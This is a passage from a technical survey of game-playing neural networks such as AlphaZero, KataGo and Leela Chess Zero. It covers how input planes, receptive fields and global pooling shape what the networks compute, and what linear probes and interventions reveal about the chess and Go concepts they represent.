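History is the only addition that contains new information, but how much it helps depends on the task. It helps a great deal in predicting human moves. It raised AlphaGo's accuracy on that task by seven points, probably because players often reply near the opponent's last move.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in chess. Its network, a transformer, predicts the moves of online players of all levels. It was right 54.0% of the time when given only the current position and 55.4% when given seven earlier ones as well. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. The benefit declined steadily as players' ratings rose, which fits the paper's explanation that past moves reveal something about the player.

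History seems to matter less for playing well. Without search, AlphaGo's network won 25% of its games when given only the stones and 30% when also given history. McGrath and colleagues remark that the longer history gives AlphaZero only a marginal gain in chess, which is consistent with the low attribution that Czech and colleagues found. The exception is AlphaGo with search, where history raised the share of wins from 15% to 34%. A search needs a short list of plausible moves, and a network that predicts expert moves well can supply one even if its first choice is no better.

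### Why redundant planes help

Czech and colleagues explain their result by saying that the new planes provide essential information in advance, so that the network needn't compute it. That leaves open why computing it is a problem for a network with millions of weights. There are three plausible reasons, and they lead to different predictions:

| Reason | With longer training | With more blocks | Where the gain appears |
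|---|---|---|---|
| Learning is slow | Gain shrinks | Little change | In all kinds of positions |
| The network is too shallow | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Where the fact takes many steps to compute |
| The fact rarely matters | Gain shrinks very slowly | Little change | In a few unusual positions |

The planes for all own pieces and all enemy pieces are good evidence that slow learning is part of the explanation, because they don't let the network compute anything new. Suppose a filter has weight wᵢ on the plane for own pieces of type i and weight m on the plane for all own pieces. A piece of type i then contributes wᵢ + m. A filter without the extra plane can do the same by using wᵢ + m as its weight for type i.

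The extra plane speeds up learning. Suppose a training step would raise each of the six weights wᵢ by a small amount d, because own pieces of every type matter on some square. Plain gradient descent then also raises the extra plane's weight m by 6d, since that plane is active whenever any of the six is. Each piece's contribution rises by 7d instead of d, so the network learns "an own piece stands here" seven times as fast as it would without the extra plane.

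KataGo's results also fit the slow-learning explanation. Wu's extra targets gave the network more detailed feedback but no new input, and they sped up training by slightly more than the Go-specific planes did. But the comparison stopped after two days, when even the full version still had much room to improve, so it can't show whether the gap would have closed with more training.

Depth should matter most for facts that connect distant parts of the board, such as the outcome of a ladder or the material balance. AlphaGo's network, which benefited from such planes, had only 13 layers. The chess engine Stockfish uses an even shallower evaluation network, with just a few layers and no convolutions, because it must run the network many millions of times per second. Version 18, released in 2026, added inputs that mark threatened pieces, and the developers report that this made evaluations more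 accurate. Version 19 dropped the redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers of the strongest chess engine therefore still find it worthwhile to design inputs by hand. Nobody has yet published the decisive experiment, which would train networks of different depths with and without the same planes until they stop improving.

Rare cases would explain why liberty planes helped AlphaGo win games without improving its accuracy. A fact that decides one move in a hundred has little effect on average accuracy, and for the same reason training provides little pressure to learn it. Similarly, when Monroe and colleagues trained chess networks for playing strength, they included castling rights, repetitions and the no-progress count, and saw no difference in early experiments. Eight past positions don't always reveal whether a player may still castle, so some of this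 information was new to the network, but it didn't matter often enough to affect the results noticeably.

None of these runs shows what a network computes internally. Without its liberty planes, KataGo may still count liberties accurately but use some of its channels to do so, or it may not count them and play worse. Likewise, a plane that makes no difference may contain information that the network computes anyway or never uses.

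### What Leela Chess Zero and KataGo use in 2026

Both projects started with convolutional networks and have since moved to transformers. A chess transformer represents each of the 64 squares with its own list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention allows each square to draw directly on information from any other, however far away.

Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* describes the older design, in which 112 planes enter a stack of residual blocks, typically between 10 blocks with 128 channels and 24 blocks with 320. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the released network BT4 is a transformer with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square.

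The input has barely changed. Monroe and colleagues, whose transformer design the project uses, kept the same 112 planes but read them square by square, as a list of 112 numbers for each square. They divide the no-progress count by 100. The planes still include the two constant ones, which are left over from the convolutional networks. If earlier positions are missing, the program repeats the oldest one it has.

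The architecture made a large difference when the input was nearly the same. Monroe and colleagues had Leela Chess Zero play 2,000 games at each of three speeds, using either a transformer with 191 million weights or a convolutional network with 195 million. The transformer was ahead by 105 to 112 Elo points. The gap was 278 points when both networks played their most probable move without search.

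This qualifies the 2023 finding by Czech and colleagues that better input planes improved chess play more than switching to transformers did. Their pure transformer played worse than the convolutional network, and a hybrid of the two gained only about 30 points. The transformer in Leela Chess Zero has an attention mechanism that adapts to the geometry of chess, so a rook's square can easily use information from the squares the rook can reach. Like derived planes, this shortens the path between distant squares that affect each other. Leela Chess Zero's input doesn't include derived planes, so whether they would still help such a network is an open question.

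KataGo remained convolutional for longer. In early 2023 it replaced its original residual network with a nested-block design, and its training log records the first such network with improved output heads that June. In 2026 the project also released a transformer design. The Go analysis service AI Sensei, in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

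Some convolutional networks still use input like KataGo's. *vibego b7c106nbt*, a small Go network trained to imitate one of KataGo's nested-block networks, takes 14 planes and two global numbers from a later version of KataGo's input format.

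## What the architecture alone implies about internal features

Comparison runs measure how much an input plane helps the network, but not what happens to the plane's content inside it. A researcher can work out part of this without examining a trained network, because the layout of the convolutions limits which information about the board can reach each part of the network.

### How far information travels

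Each 3×3 convolution moves information by at most one square in any direction, including diagonally. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero begin with a single convolution, and each block after it contains two more. After k blocks, an activation's receptive field, the part of the board it can depend on, extends up to 1 + 2k squares in every direction.

| Blocks | Reach in squares | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
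| 0 | 1 | 3×3 |
| 1 | 3 | 7×7 |
| 2 | 5 | 11×11 |
| 3 | 7 | 15×15 |
| 9 | 19 | 39×39 |
| 20 | 41 | 83×83 |

Opposite corners of a chessboard are seven squares apart, so a feature at one corner can depend on the input at the other only after three blocks. On a 19×19 Go board, opposite corners are 18 points apart, which takes nine blocks because eight reach only 17 points.

Take a bishop on a1 that may or may not attack h8, depending on whether the six squares in between are empty. One way to compute this is to pass a mark along the diagonal. For each square, a filter looks at the lower left neighbour and adds 1 if a bishop stands there, 1 if that neighbour already has a mark, and −1 if any other piece stands there. A positive sum marks the square as attacked. The initial convolution marks b2, the first block c3 and d4, the second e5 and f6, and the third g7 and h8. If a knight stands on e5,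 then e5 still gets its mark, but the sum for f6 is 1 − 1 = 0 and the line ends there. (A real network would also have to copy the pieces forward and avoid counting old marks twice, which takes a few more weights.)

The network can combine information from both ends of a diagonal at a square in the middle. Since d4 is three squares from a1 and four from h8, an activation on d4 can depend on the whole diagonal after two blocks. But AlphaZero's output lists a move under its starting square, so for a bishop on a1 to capture on h8, it helps to have the information on a1, which takes a third block. McGrath and colleagues found diagonal moves of at most three squares after the first block of their chess network, as the formula predicts.

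The same arithmetic applies to ladders in Go. If a stone that would break a ladder is 12 points away from the chase, the network needs at least six blocks before that stone can affect its features at the chase. In at least one trained Go network, this kind of information appears roughly as early as the limit allows.

Reach is only an upper limit on which squares can influence a feature. Seven convolutions give just one route from a1 to h8, a diagonal step every time, but 393² = 154,449 routes from a square back to itself on a board large enough for the edges not to matter. In an untrained network, whose weights are random, nearby squares therefore have far more influence than distant ones. Training can strengthen the few routes from distant squares, and additional blocks create more of them.

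*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) argues that AlphaZero-style programs struggle with ladders and other board-wide patterns mainly because convolutions are designed to capture local ones. It alternates residual blocks with transformer blocks to address this. Nine residual blocks are enough to cover the board, so lack of reach can't explain the trouble in a twenty-block network, but the scarcity of long routes early in training could.

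### Why features tend to stay on their squares

Every channel is the same size as the board, and a block only adds corrections to its input, so the activation for e4 in channel 10 carries over to the same position in the next block unless a correction changes it. To move a feature, a block must subtract it from one position and add it at another. A channel that tracks attacked squares therefore probably marks them at their own positions. Researchers rely on this when they draw activations on a chessboard.

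McGrath and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a channel's activations line up with the board squares they describe, because the architecture favours this alignment but doesn't strictly enforce it. For example, a filter whose only nonzero weight is a 1 on the upper neighbour copies a channel one row down. If all later filters read the feature one row lower, the network plays as before, apart from the effect of losing the bottom row's values. A drawing of the shifted channel would show the pattern one row below the squares it describes.

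The receptive field also limits how far information about a square can spread. After the first block, that information can be at most three squares away, but from the third block on it can be anywhere on a chessboard. Alignment is therefore a safer assumption in early blocks than in late ones.

The output format also affects where features are useful. AlphaZero's policy head for chess gives 73 move probabilities for each square, so it is convenient if facts about a piece on e2 are stored at e2 after the last block. AlphaGo Zero's policy head ends with a layer that has a separate weight for every pairing of a board point with a move, so it can correct for any displacement of facts from the points they describe. Some facts, such as who is ahead or whether it is time to pass, don't belong to a particular square, and the architecture doesn't determine where the network stores them.

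### The same weights on every square

If S shifts a position by some number of squares and C is a convolution, then away from the edges

C(S(x)) = S(C(x)).

Shifting a board position and then convolving it gives the same result as convolving it and then shifting the output. A filter that detects a shape in one corner of a Go board therefore also detects it in the centre, and it can learn from all 361 points of each training position.

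Silver and colleagues list several chess rules that depend on square or direction, including the pawn's double step, promotion on the last rank, pawns moving only forward, and castling that differs between kingside and queenside. The direction of the pawns is the easiest to handle, because a filter can have different weights above and below its centre and the program turns the board so that the current player's pawns always move up. Rules for particular ranks are harder. A pawn on e2 can advance two squares and a pawn on e4 can't, but the first convolution gives the same result for both if the pieces around them are the same.

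The network can distinguish the two pawns by their distance from the edge. For e2, the nearest point off the board is two squares away, which is within reach after one block. By then, every square except the four central ones has an edge within reach. After two blocks, the distances to the edges within reach are different for every square, so the network can in principle apply a different rule to each of the 64 squares. A convolutional network can therefore learn the rules of chess, but it must first compute each square's location.

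Because convolution doesn't share weights between rotated or reflected patterns, a shape with no symmetry needs a separate filter for each of its eight orientations. If every feature occupied one channel per orientation, 256 channels could hold only 32 features. A researcher who finds a channel for ladders that run in one direction should expect to find the other directions elsewhere in the network. AlphaGo Zero's training on rotated and reflected positions encourages it to learn all eight versions equally well, but their weights remain separate.

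### How the edge becomes visible

In Go, an empty point has a 0 in both stone planes, and so does a point beyond the edge if the network uses zero padding. A filter applied only to these planes can't distinguish a lone stone in the corner, which has two liberties, from one in the centre, which has four.

The edge shows up only where some plane has non-zero numbers next to it. Take a plane of ones on a 4×4 board and a filter with weight 8 on the centre and −1 on each of the eight neighbours:

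```
Plane of ones    Result
1 1 1 1          5 3 3 5
1 1 1 1          3 0 0 3
1 1 1 1          3 0 0 3
1 1 1 1          5 3 3 5
```

On a plane of ones, a convolutional filter can count each point's off-board neighbours. On a plane of zeros, the same filter gives 0 everywhere. Modern Descartes' *How to Detect Edges using ConvNets* (2016) gives edge detection as the purpose of the plane of ones in the original AlphaGo's input, a plane that looks useless because it never changes.

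AlphaGo Zero dropped that plane and kept only one constant plane, for colour, which is all zeros when White is to move. As a result, the first convolution could detect the edge on Black's turns but not on White's. To fix this, Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation, added an 18th plane of ones when White is to move. One of the two colour planes is now always all ones, so a filter with equal weights on both detects the edge equally well for either side.

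The Leela Zero project calls the original imbalance slight, and there is good reason to believe this because each convolution also adds a constant to every channel, in Leela Zero's case as part of batch normalisation. Even an input of zeros can therefore produce a channel with the same positive number on every point, and the next convolution can detect the edge of the board from that channel. White's disadvantage is that the network detects the edge one convolution later and perhaps uses a few channels to do so. The project gives no figure for the effect on playing strength.

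AlphaZero's Go input has the same imbalance. Its chess input has more constant planes, but when neither side can castle and the colour plane is zero, only the two move-count planes still reveal the edge, and their values change during the game. Leela Chess Zero avoids this problem by including a plane of ones. KataGo's "on board" plane serves the same purpose in Go, and it is especially useful because Wu trained a single network for boards from 9×9 to 19×19.

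### Global pooling

KataGo also has a way round the limits on reach. Global pooling summarises a whole channel in three numbers and makes them available at every point. For a channel with values g on a board b points wide, let m be the mean of the b² values. The three numbers are

m, m × (b − 14)/10, and the maximum of g.

The 14 is the midpoint between the smallest and largest board widths. The second number lets the next step treat the same mean differently on small and large boards. That step can only add up weighted inputs, so it can't multiply the mean by the board's width itself. If a channel on a 19×19 board has ones at three points and zeros elsewhere, the three numbers are about 0.0083, 0.0042 and 1.

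A learned matrix W then turns the list p of these numbers into one adjustment for each of the remaining channels, the same at every point:

x′ = x + Wp.

KataGo's 20-block network pools 64 of its 256 channels in this way and uses the resulting 192 numbers to adjust the other 192 channels. It does this in three of the blocks, spaced at regular intervals, and again in the policy head.

Ko fights are an obvious use for global pooling. A player who is barred from recapturing immediately must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, so whether to start a ko fight depends on threats all over the board. If a channel marks these threats, its maximum shows whether there are any and its mean indicates how many, but neither shows where they are. Wu expects global information to help in other games too, because strong players prefer simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when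 behind.

Wu tested this by training KataGo without pooling in the blocks and with pooling in the policy head only for the decision to pass. After about two days, this version had an Elo rating of 1153, compared with 1329 for the full version, which would be expected to win about 73% of games between them. The reduced version needed 1.60 times as much training as the full version to reach 1153. Both versions kept pooling in the value head, so the comparison probably understates how much pooling helps.

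Wu found that pooling had little effect early on and more later. KataGo's first convolution is 5×5, so without pooling its reach after k blocks is 2 + 2k points. Its main run started with six blocks, whose reach of 14 points is too short to link opposite corners, and switched after about 18 hours to ten blocks, whose reach of 22 is more than enough. If pooling helped only by extending the reach, the gain should have been largest in those first hours. A likelier explanation is that pooling supplies in one step a summary that convolutions would need many steps to collect, though the early networks may simply have been too weak to use distant information.

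Chess programs use similar shortcuts. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) pools a quarter of its channels in every second block. On held-out data, the convolutional design's prediction error was 0.0060 nats (units of information) lower than that of plain attention, but 0.0090 nats higher than that of the best attention design, which adapts to the board position. The project kept convolution because attention ran more slowly and used more memory. Leela Chess Zero's convolutional networks use squeeze-and-excitation layers, which rescale each channel using information from the whole board.

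In all these networks, the formula 1 + 2k no longer gives a limit from the first such shortcut onward. It holds in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Leela Zero, which have no such shortcuts.

### What remains open until someone looks

A network with random weights has the same receptive fields, skip connections and padding as a trained one. The architecture therefore guarantees that no activation on h8 depends on a bishop on a1 before the third block, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network computes the attack in that block. The network might compute it in the twelfth block, or only estimate it roughly from how often long diagonals are open.

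These limits help in judging what researchers find. McGrath and colleagues measured which pieces tend to be present when a given activation is high. One first-block activation on e4 tended to be high when rooks were on a1 and a8. It can't depend on those rooks, because they are four files away and a first-block activation depends only on squares up to three away. The researchers explain that it responds to a pattern near e4 that occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks are still on their starting squares.

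The limits apply to single activations, but a linear probe usually takes in all 64 squares at once, so it can combine distant squares that no convolution has linked yet. For example, a probe on the input planes can detect whether a bishop on a1 attacks an enemy piece on h8. It adds 1 for the bishop, 1 for the enemy piece and −1 for every piece in between, and registers an attack if the total is above 1.5. No weighted sum of the input can do this for all bishops and all targets together, for the same reason that none could detect contact in the toy game. A probe's success on an early block is therefore evidence of computation by the network only if the same probe does worse on the input.

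## Linear probes in AlphaZero's chess network

McGrath and colleagues carried out the best-known search for chess concepts inside a trained convolutional network. They released it as a preprint in November 2021 and published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a year later. Most of the team worked at DeepMind and Google, and it included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. The researchers fitted linear probes for a long list of concepts, at every block and at many stages of training.

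### How the probes work

The researchers trained their own AlphaZero network for a million steps, each on 4,096 positions from self-play. They then studied the network without its tree search.

The probes used positions from human games, which the network had never seen. McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, computed the network's activations for every position and removed duplicates. From the remaining positions they sampled 100,000 to fit each probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. That is about one fitting position per game, so the fitting set rarely includes a nearly identical position from a move or two before a test position.

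Some of the concepts are terms from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, released in 2016, when the engine's developers still wrote that function by hand. The function's terms include material, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, space, threats against enemy pieces, and imbalance, which adjusts the material score for particular combinations of pieces. The team programmed another 116 concepts themselves, including simple ones, such as whether the player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and harder ones, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move.

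Let z be the 16,384 activations that leave a block, w a list of as many weights, and b a constant. The probe's prediction is

ĉ = w·z + b for scores and counts, and
ĉ = σ(w·z + b) for yes/no concepts,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting looks for the weights that minimise

average of (ĉ − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|,

where c is the true value of the concept. The second term makes every non-zero weight costly, so the probe tends to use only a few activations. The researchers chose the strength λ of this penalty by its effect on held-out positions. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, and every combination of concept, block and training stage gets a new probe.

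For scores and counts, the measure of success is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A probe that always predicts the average gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. For yes/no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative positions and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. Balancing left less data for some rare concepts, but every yes/no probe had at least 50,363 positions for fitting.

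A high score could be due to the probe rather than anything the network has learned, so the team compared it with three baselines. They fitted the same kind of probe to the input planes, to the activations of a network with random weights, and to random targets. The input baseline shows how much a weighted sum can extract before the network computes anything. The random network shows how much arbitrary convolutions help, since they also combine the planes in new ways, some of which may be useful by chance. The probes for random targets scored zero everywhere. This is the weakest check, because no method can predict random targets for positions it has not seen. It would mainly expose a mistake such as including test positions in the fitting data.

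### What becomes readable at which depth

The trained network gives quite different profiles for different concepts:

| Concept | Where a linear probe can read it |
|---|---|
| Differences in piece counts | Already in the input |
| Player is in check | Builds up over the early blocks |
| Player can capture the enemy queen | Builds up over the early blocks |
| Opponent could give mate in one | Improves throughout the network |
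| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| Stockfish's threats | Peaks early, then fades |
| Stockfish's imbalance | Early blocks, but not the last |
| Concepts about pawns | Poorly |

A linear probe can calculate piece counts directly from the input planes. For example, multiplying every entry of the player's pawn plane by 1 and every entry of the opponent's by −1, then adding the results, gives the exact difference in pawns. If a probe on block 10 recovers this number, the network has preserved the information but has not necessarily computed anything.

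However, no single weighted sum of the input can detect checks or captures of the queen for every attacker and every square, just as none can detect all attacks by a bishop. The rise in the scores for both features over the early blocks is therefore good evidence that the network computes them, and it fits the limits on how far each block can carry information.

A threat of mate is harder to detect. The opponent needs a move that attacks the king, the king must have no safe square, and no piece may be able to capture the attacker or block the line. The probe's score for this concept keeps rising through the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network "arguably" encodes some planning one step ahead. Their caution is reasonable, since a probe could do fairly well by detecting an exposed king with an enemy queen nearby.

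Most scores level off at around block 10, halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that are not on their list of concepts. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, provide some evidence of move selection in the later layers of a different network, a 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero. They attached its policy head to each earlier layer in turn and had the resulting players compete. Counting layers from 0, the Elo rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10, but reached 2,268 by the last layer. The early ratings probably understate what those layers contain, because the policy head was trained only on the last layer's output. Still, the network seems to turn features into good moves mostly in its later layers.

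The fading scores are harder to interpret. A later block may erase a feature or convert it into a form that no weighted sum can read, or the network may have replaced Stockfish's formula with something better. Training history supports the last explanation for threats, because AlphaZero's activations agreed more with Stockfish's threat score as it grew stronger, then less as it improved further. The material score follows a similar course, becoming less predictable from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps, although material matters as much as ever.

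The poor results for pawns may have a similar cause. Stockfish's pawn score adds up small bonuses and penalties for features such as doubled and isolated pawns, with weights that its developers tuned for Stockfish. A network could evaluate pawn structures well without computing that sum.

### When it appears in training

Linear probes predict many concepts poorly at every depth of the network until about 32,000 training steps, roughly 3% of the full run, and then their accuracy rises quickly. McGrath and colleagues compared this timing with two other kinds of evidence.

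For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's network gave all first moves about the same probability. Within the next 30,000 or so, it adopted 1.e4 and 1.d4, the two most popular first moves in human chess, and settled on 2.Nf3 as the standard follow-up to 1.e4 e5.

Kramnik also analysed games between versions of the program from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges, while the version at 32,000 valued them soundly. The later version won all 100 of their games. He thought the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. Against the version at 32,000, the version at 64,000 won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. These observations don't depend on probes, so they make it less likely that the jump near 32,000 steps is an artefact of the probing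 method. They can't show which concept caused the improvement in play, because so many concepts became readable at about the same time.

The team also published the full set of probe results for a second network, trained from a different random start. This is useful because separate runs can end up with very different preferences. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four fully trained networks gave 3…Nf6 a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Outsiders can't probe these networks because DeepMind has not released the weights. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) instead applies the same kind of probe to open networks from Leela Chess Zero.

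### The largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors of a good probe, the one that predicts Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the fully trained network. They selected the test positions with the largest 0.05% of errors, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

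Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and a white rook can recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function gives Black a large advantage because White is temporarily a queen down, although the position is about even. Stockfish's search avoids this problem by continuing until the exchange is over before using the evaluation. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so a simulation may stop halfway through an exchange, and the network's forecast is then useful only if it accounts for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues therefore propose that the network encodes a minimal form of look-ahead, and that the probe picks this up even though it was fitted to Stockfish's score, which includes no look-ahead.

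A simpler possible explanation is that the probe underestimates large advantages, as probes tend to do when they are fitted to mostly balanced positions with a penalty on their weights. Good players rarely play on a queen down, so such positions occur mostly in the middle of an exchange. The probe's errors would then favour the side that is temporarily behind, and the worst would involve queens because queens are worth the most. Testing the probe on equally lopsided positions in which the extra queen is safe could distinguish the two explanations. If it gets those right and still errs during exchanges, the activations must contain information about the recapture.

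### Concepts and the value head

The probes go from activations to concepts. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a model that goes from concepts to the network's forecast v:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b).

Here c is a short list of concept values, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the value head's output. The first version used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one difference was nonzero. For example, suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2, and a knight is worth three pawns and a queen nine, their textbook values. A player up a knight but down a pawn gets tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.38, and one up a queen gets tanh(1.8) ≈ 0.95.

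The fitted weights are meaningless at the start of training, but by 128,000 steps they have settled near the values that players commonly use. The journal version averages over three training runs, so this result does not depend on a single network.

The second version used six Stockfish terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material and space were the first to get weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important from 32,000 steps on, when their probe scores also rose sharply. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon lost it.

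The piece values show that AlphaZero's forecasts are sensible and when they became so, but they can't show that the network counts pieces. The value head learns to predict results, and a side with an extra queen usually wins, so this regression would give a queen a large weight for any accurate forecast, however a program arrived at it. The six terms are also correlated (a side with more pieces usually has more mobility), and a regression can divide the weight between correlated terms in several ways.

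Imbalance is a more informative case because two separate methods agree on it. Probes can read it from the early blocks but not from the last, and the forecast hardly depends on it. Apparently, the network either computes something close to Stockfish's imbalance as a step toward other features, or produces this information as an accidental by-product of them.

### What a score is worth

No block can add information about the position, so a probe's score can only reflect how easy the information is to read. McGrath and colleagues formalize this with predictive V-information, which measures how much an observer can learn from data using only a certain family of functions. If those functions are linear, it is proportional to the r² of the best one. A rise in r² from the input to block 10 therefore means that the network has made the concept easier to read with a linear function. Later convolutions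 read their input partly in this way.

This justifies comparing scores, but it doesn't settle how high a score must be to matter. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that each score needs an estimated floor and ceiling, using the example of Othello-GPT, a language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Each move places a disc and usually flips some of the opponent's. Simple features that record where each side placed its discs, ignoring all flips, can correctly identify 76% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe on the model must score clearly above this floor to be evidence that the model tracks flips. For these colour labels, disc placement accounts for what the probe can read. If the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the floor is 80%, but the probe recovers the board, including the flips.

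In the chess experiment, the ceiling is 1 for a concept that a program computes from the board, and the floor is the input baseline. That floor is probably too low for some concepts because it includes only what a weighted sum of the planes can predict. A fairer floor would also include simple computed features that tend to accompany the concept, such as the number of attackers near the king for mate threats.

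Low scores are even harder to interpret, partly because of the penalty on weights. If one activation equals the concept's value c, a probe needs a single weight of 1. If the same signal is spread over 256 activations, each equal to c/16, it is equally strong, since the sum of squares is still c². But the probe now needs 256 weights of 1/16, which raises their sum, and so the penalty, from 1 to 16. The probe may therefore miss a feature that the network spreads thinly, even though later filters, which have no such penalty, could easily use it. Choosing λ on held-out positions helps, since it favors a smaller penalty when a larger one reduces accuracy too much, but it doesn't help with features that aren't linear. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which looks for new concepts in AlphaZero, also lists its restriction to sparse linear vectors as a limitation. So the poor scores for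 pawns don't show that the network ignores pawn structure.

### Confounders

A probe may also succeed by reading something correlated with the concept. Suppose the enemy queen has left its own half of the board in 80% of the positions where the player can capture it, and in 20% of those where the player can't. A probe that reads only the queen's location is right 80% of the time and scores 0.6. The baselines would catch this confounder, since the input planes show where the queen stands, but they would miss one that the network itself computes. For example, the network might track whether a piece attacks the queen, regardless of whether a pin to its own king prevents the capture. The two concepts differ in so few positions that a probe for one would score almost as well on the other.

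Testing a probe on positions that have the concept without the likely confounder, or the reverse, can show which of the two it detects. McGrath and colleagues used naturally occurring positions, balanced only for the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, used stricter negative examples, which match the positive ones except that the pieces forming the pattern stand elsewhere.

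Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tried to break such correlations with the shuffled starting positions of Chess960. They probed a transformer with 270 million weights that reads the position as text, not as planes. Their six concepts were strategic, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). When they fitted probes to ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960, every score fell. With the best method for each concept, the score dropped from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

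The researchers take this fall as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the cause could be the probes, which may have learned features of familiar positions, or the model, which plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess and may represent the concepts less clearly there. Fitting probes only to Chess960 might have helped distinguish these explanations, but there were just 240 such positions, 40 for each concept, so the probes' low scores may reflect a lack of data.

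Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy declined with depth, from up to 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. This decline resembles the fading of threats and imbalance in AlphaZero, but is larger. They call the late layers "alien". A simpler reading is that a layer close to the output needs to retain only what helps choose the move, which may no longer include a label such as "knight outposts".

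### From readable to used

McGrath and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the information their probes decode. They note that methods for testing causation exist, but would have required assuming a causal structure that might misrepresent the network. Later studies have intervened directly in chess networks, and two of them show how much the information a probe can decode can differ from the information the network uses.

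In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves and takes the player's rating as an extra input. It begins with convolutions and ends with two transformer blocks. The researchers selected positions in which the network predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. It chose the best move in these positions 14% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Yet linear probes for 172 concepts, such as threats against particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between rating levels, and probes fitted at one level also worked at the others.

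Part of this stability follows from the design. The rating enters only in the transformer blocks, after the convolutions have processed the board, and the skip connections carry those results forward. The interventions by Jiao and colleagues are more informative. They retrained only the policy head, separately for each of 71 concepts, and the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14% to 83%. When they trained the new heads only on activations from the highest rating level, the share still reached 80%. The activations at the lowest ratings therefore already contained the information needed for the better move, in much the same form as at the highest.

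They then left the policy head unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. This raised the share to 43%, compared with 16% when they amplified random features. At the weaker settings, the proportion of moves that failed to deal with the concept, for example by leaving a threatened piece undefended where it stood, fell from 94% to 49%. Probe accuracy changed by less than one point on average, so probing would have indicated the same knowledge before and after.

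Sandmann and colleagues found a related gap in Leela Chess Zero's transformer, using Stockfish 8's terms in a different way. They didn't fit probes. For each layer they calculated how much the moves favoured at that point would change a concept:

Δc = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where p(m) is the probability that the policy head gives to move m when it is attached to that layer. The early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favour the safety of the player's own king and moves that reduce the opponent's threats. In some puzzles, a middle layer gives the highest probability to the winning move, often a sacrifice, and the final output replaces it with a quiet one.

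When the researchers shifted the activations of a late layer to make the opponent's threats influence the network's moves less, the share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. In a separate set of puzzles that the network had solved in a middle layer and then got wrong, the same shift restored the correct answer in 72%. Because they derived the direction of the shift from its effect on the network's moves, the experiment shows that a bias toward safety drives these mistakes, but not that the network contains a feature matching Stockfish's score for threats, which is the kind of match a probe tests for.

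The depth at which a network uses a concept can also differ from the depth at which a probe first detects it, and it can vary without any change to the weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads of Maia-3, an eight-layer successor to Maia-2, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. For knight forks that attack king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers as the rating input rose from 700 to 2500. The average depth increased even for quiet moves. AlphaZero has no rating input, but its depth profiles are averages over many kinds of positions, and the network may not use a concept at the same depth in all of them.

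## Probes and behavioural tests in Go and Hex

Every concept in the chess experiments could be computed by a program, but much of what Go players talk about has no such program. *Sente*, for example, roughly means holding the initiative, and players use the word constantly without an exact definition. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) therefore took its labels from players' comments. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) probed a network that plays Hex and also tested whether the network plays as if it had the concepts that the probes find.

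### Predicting what a commentator will mention

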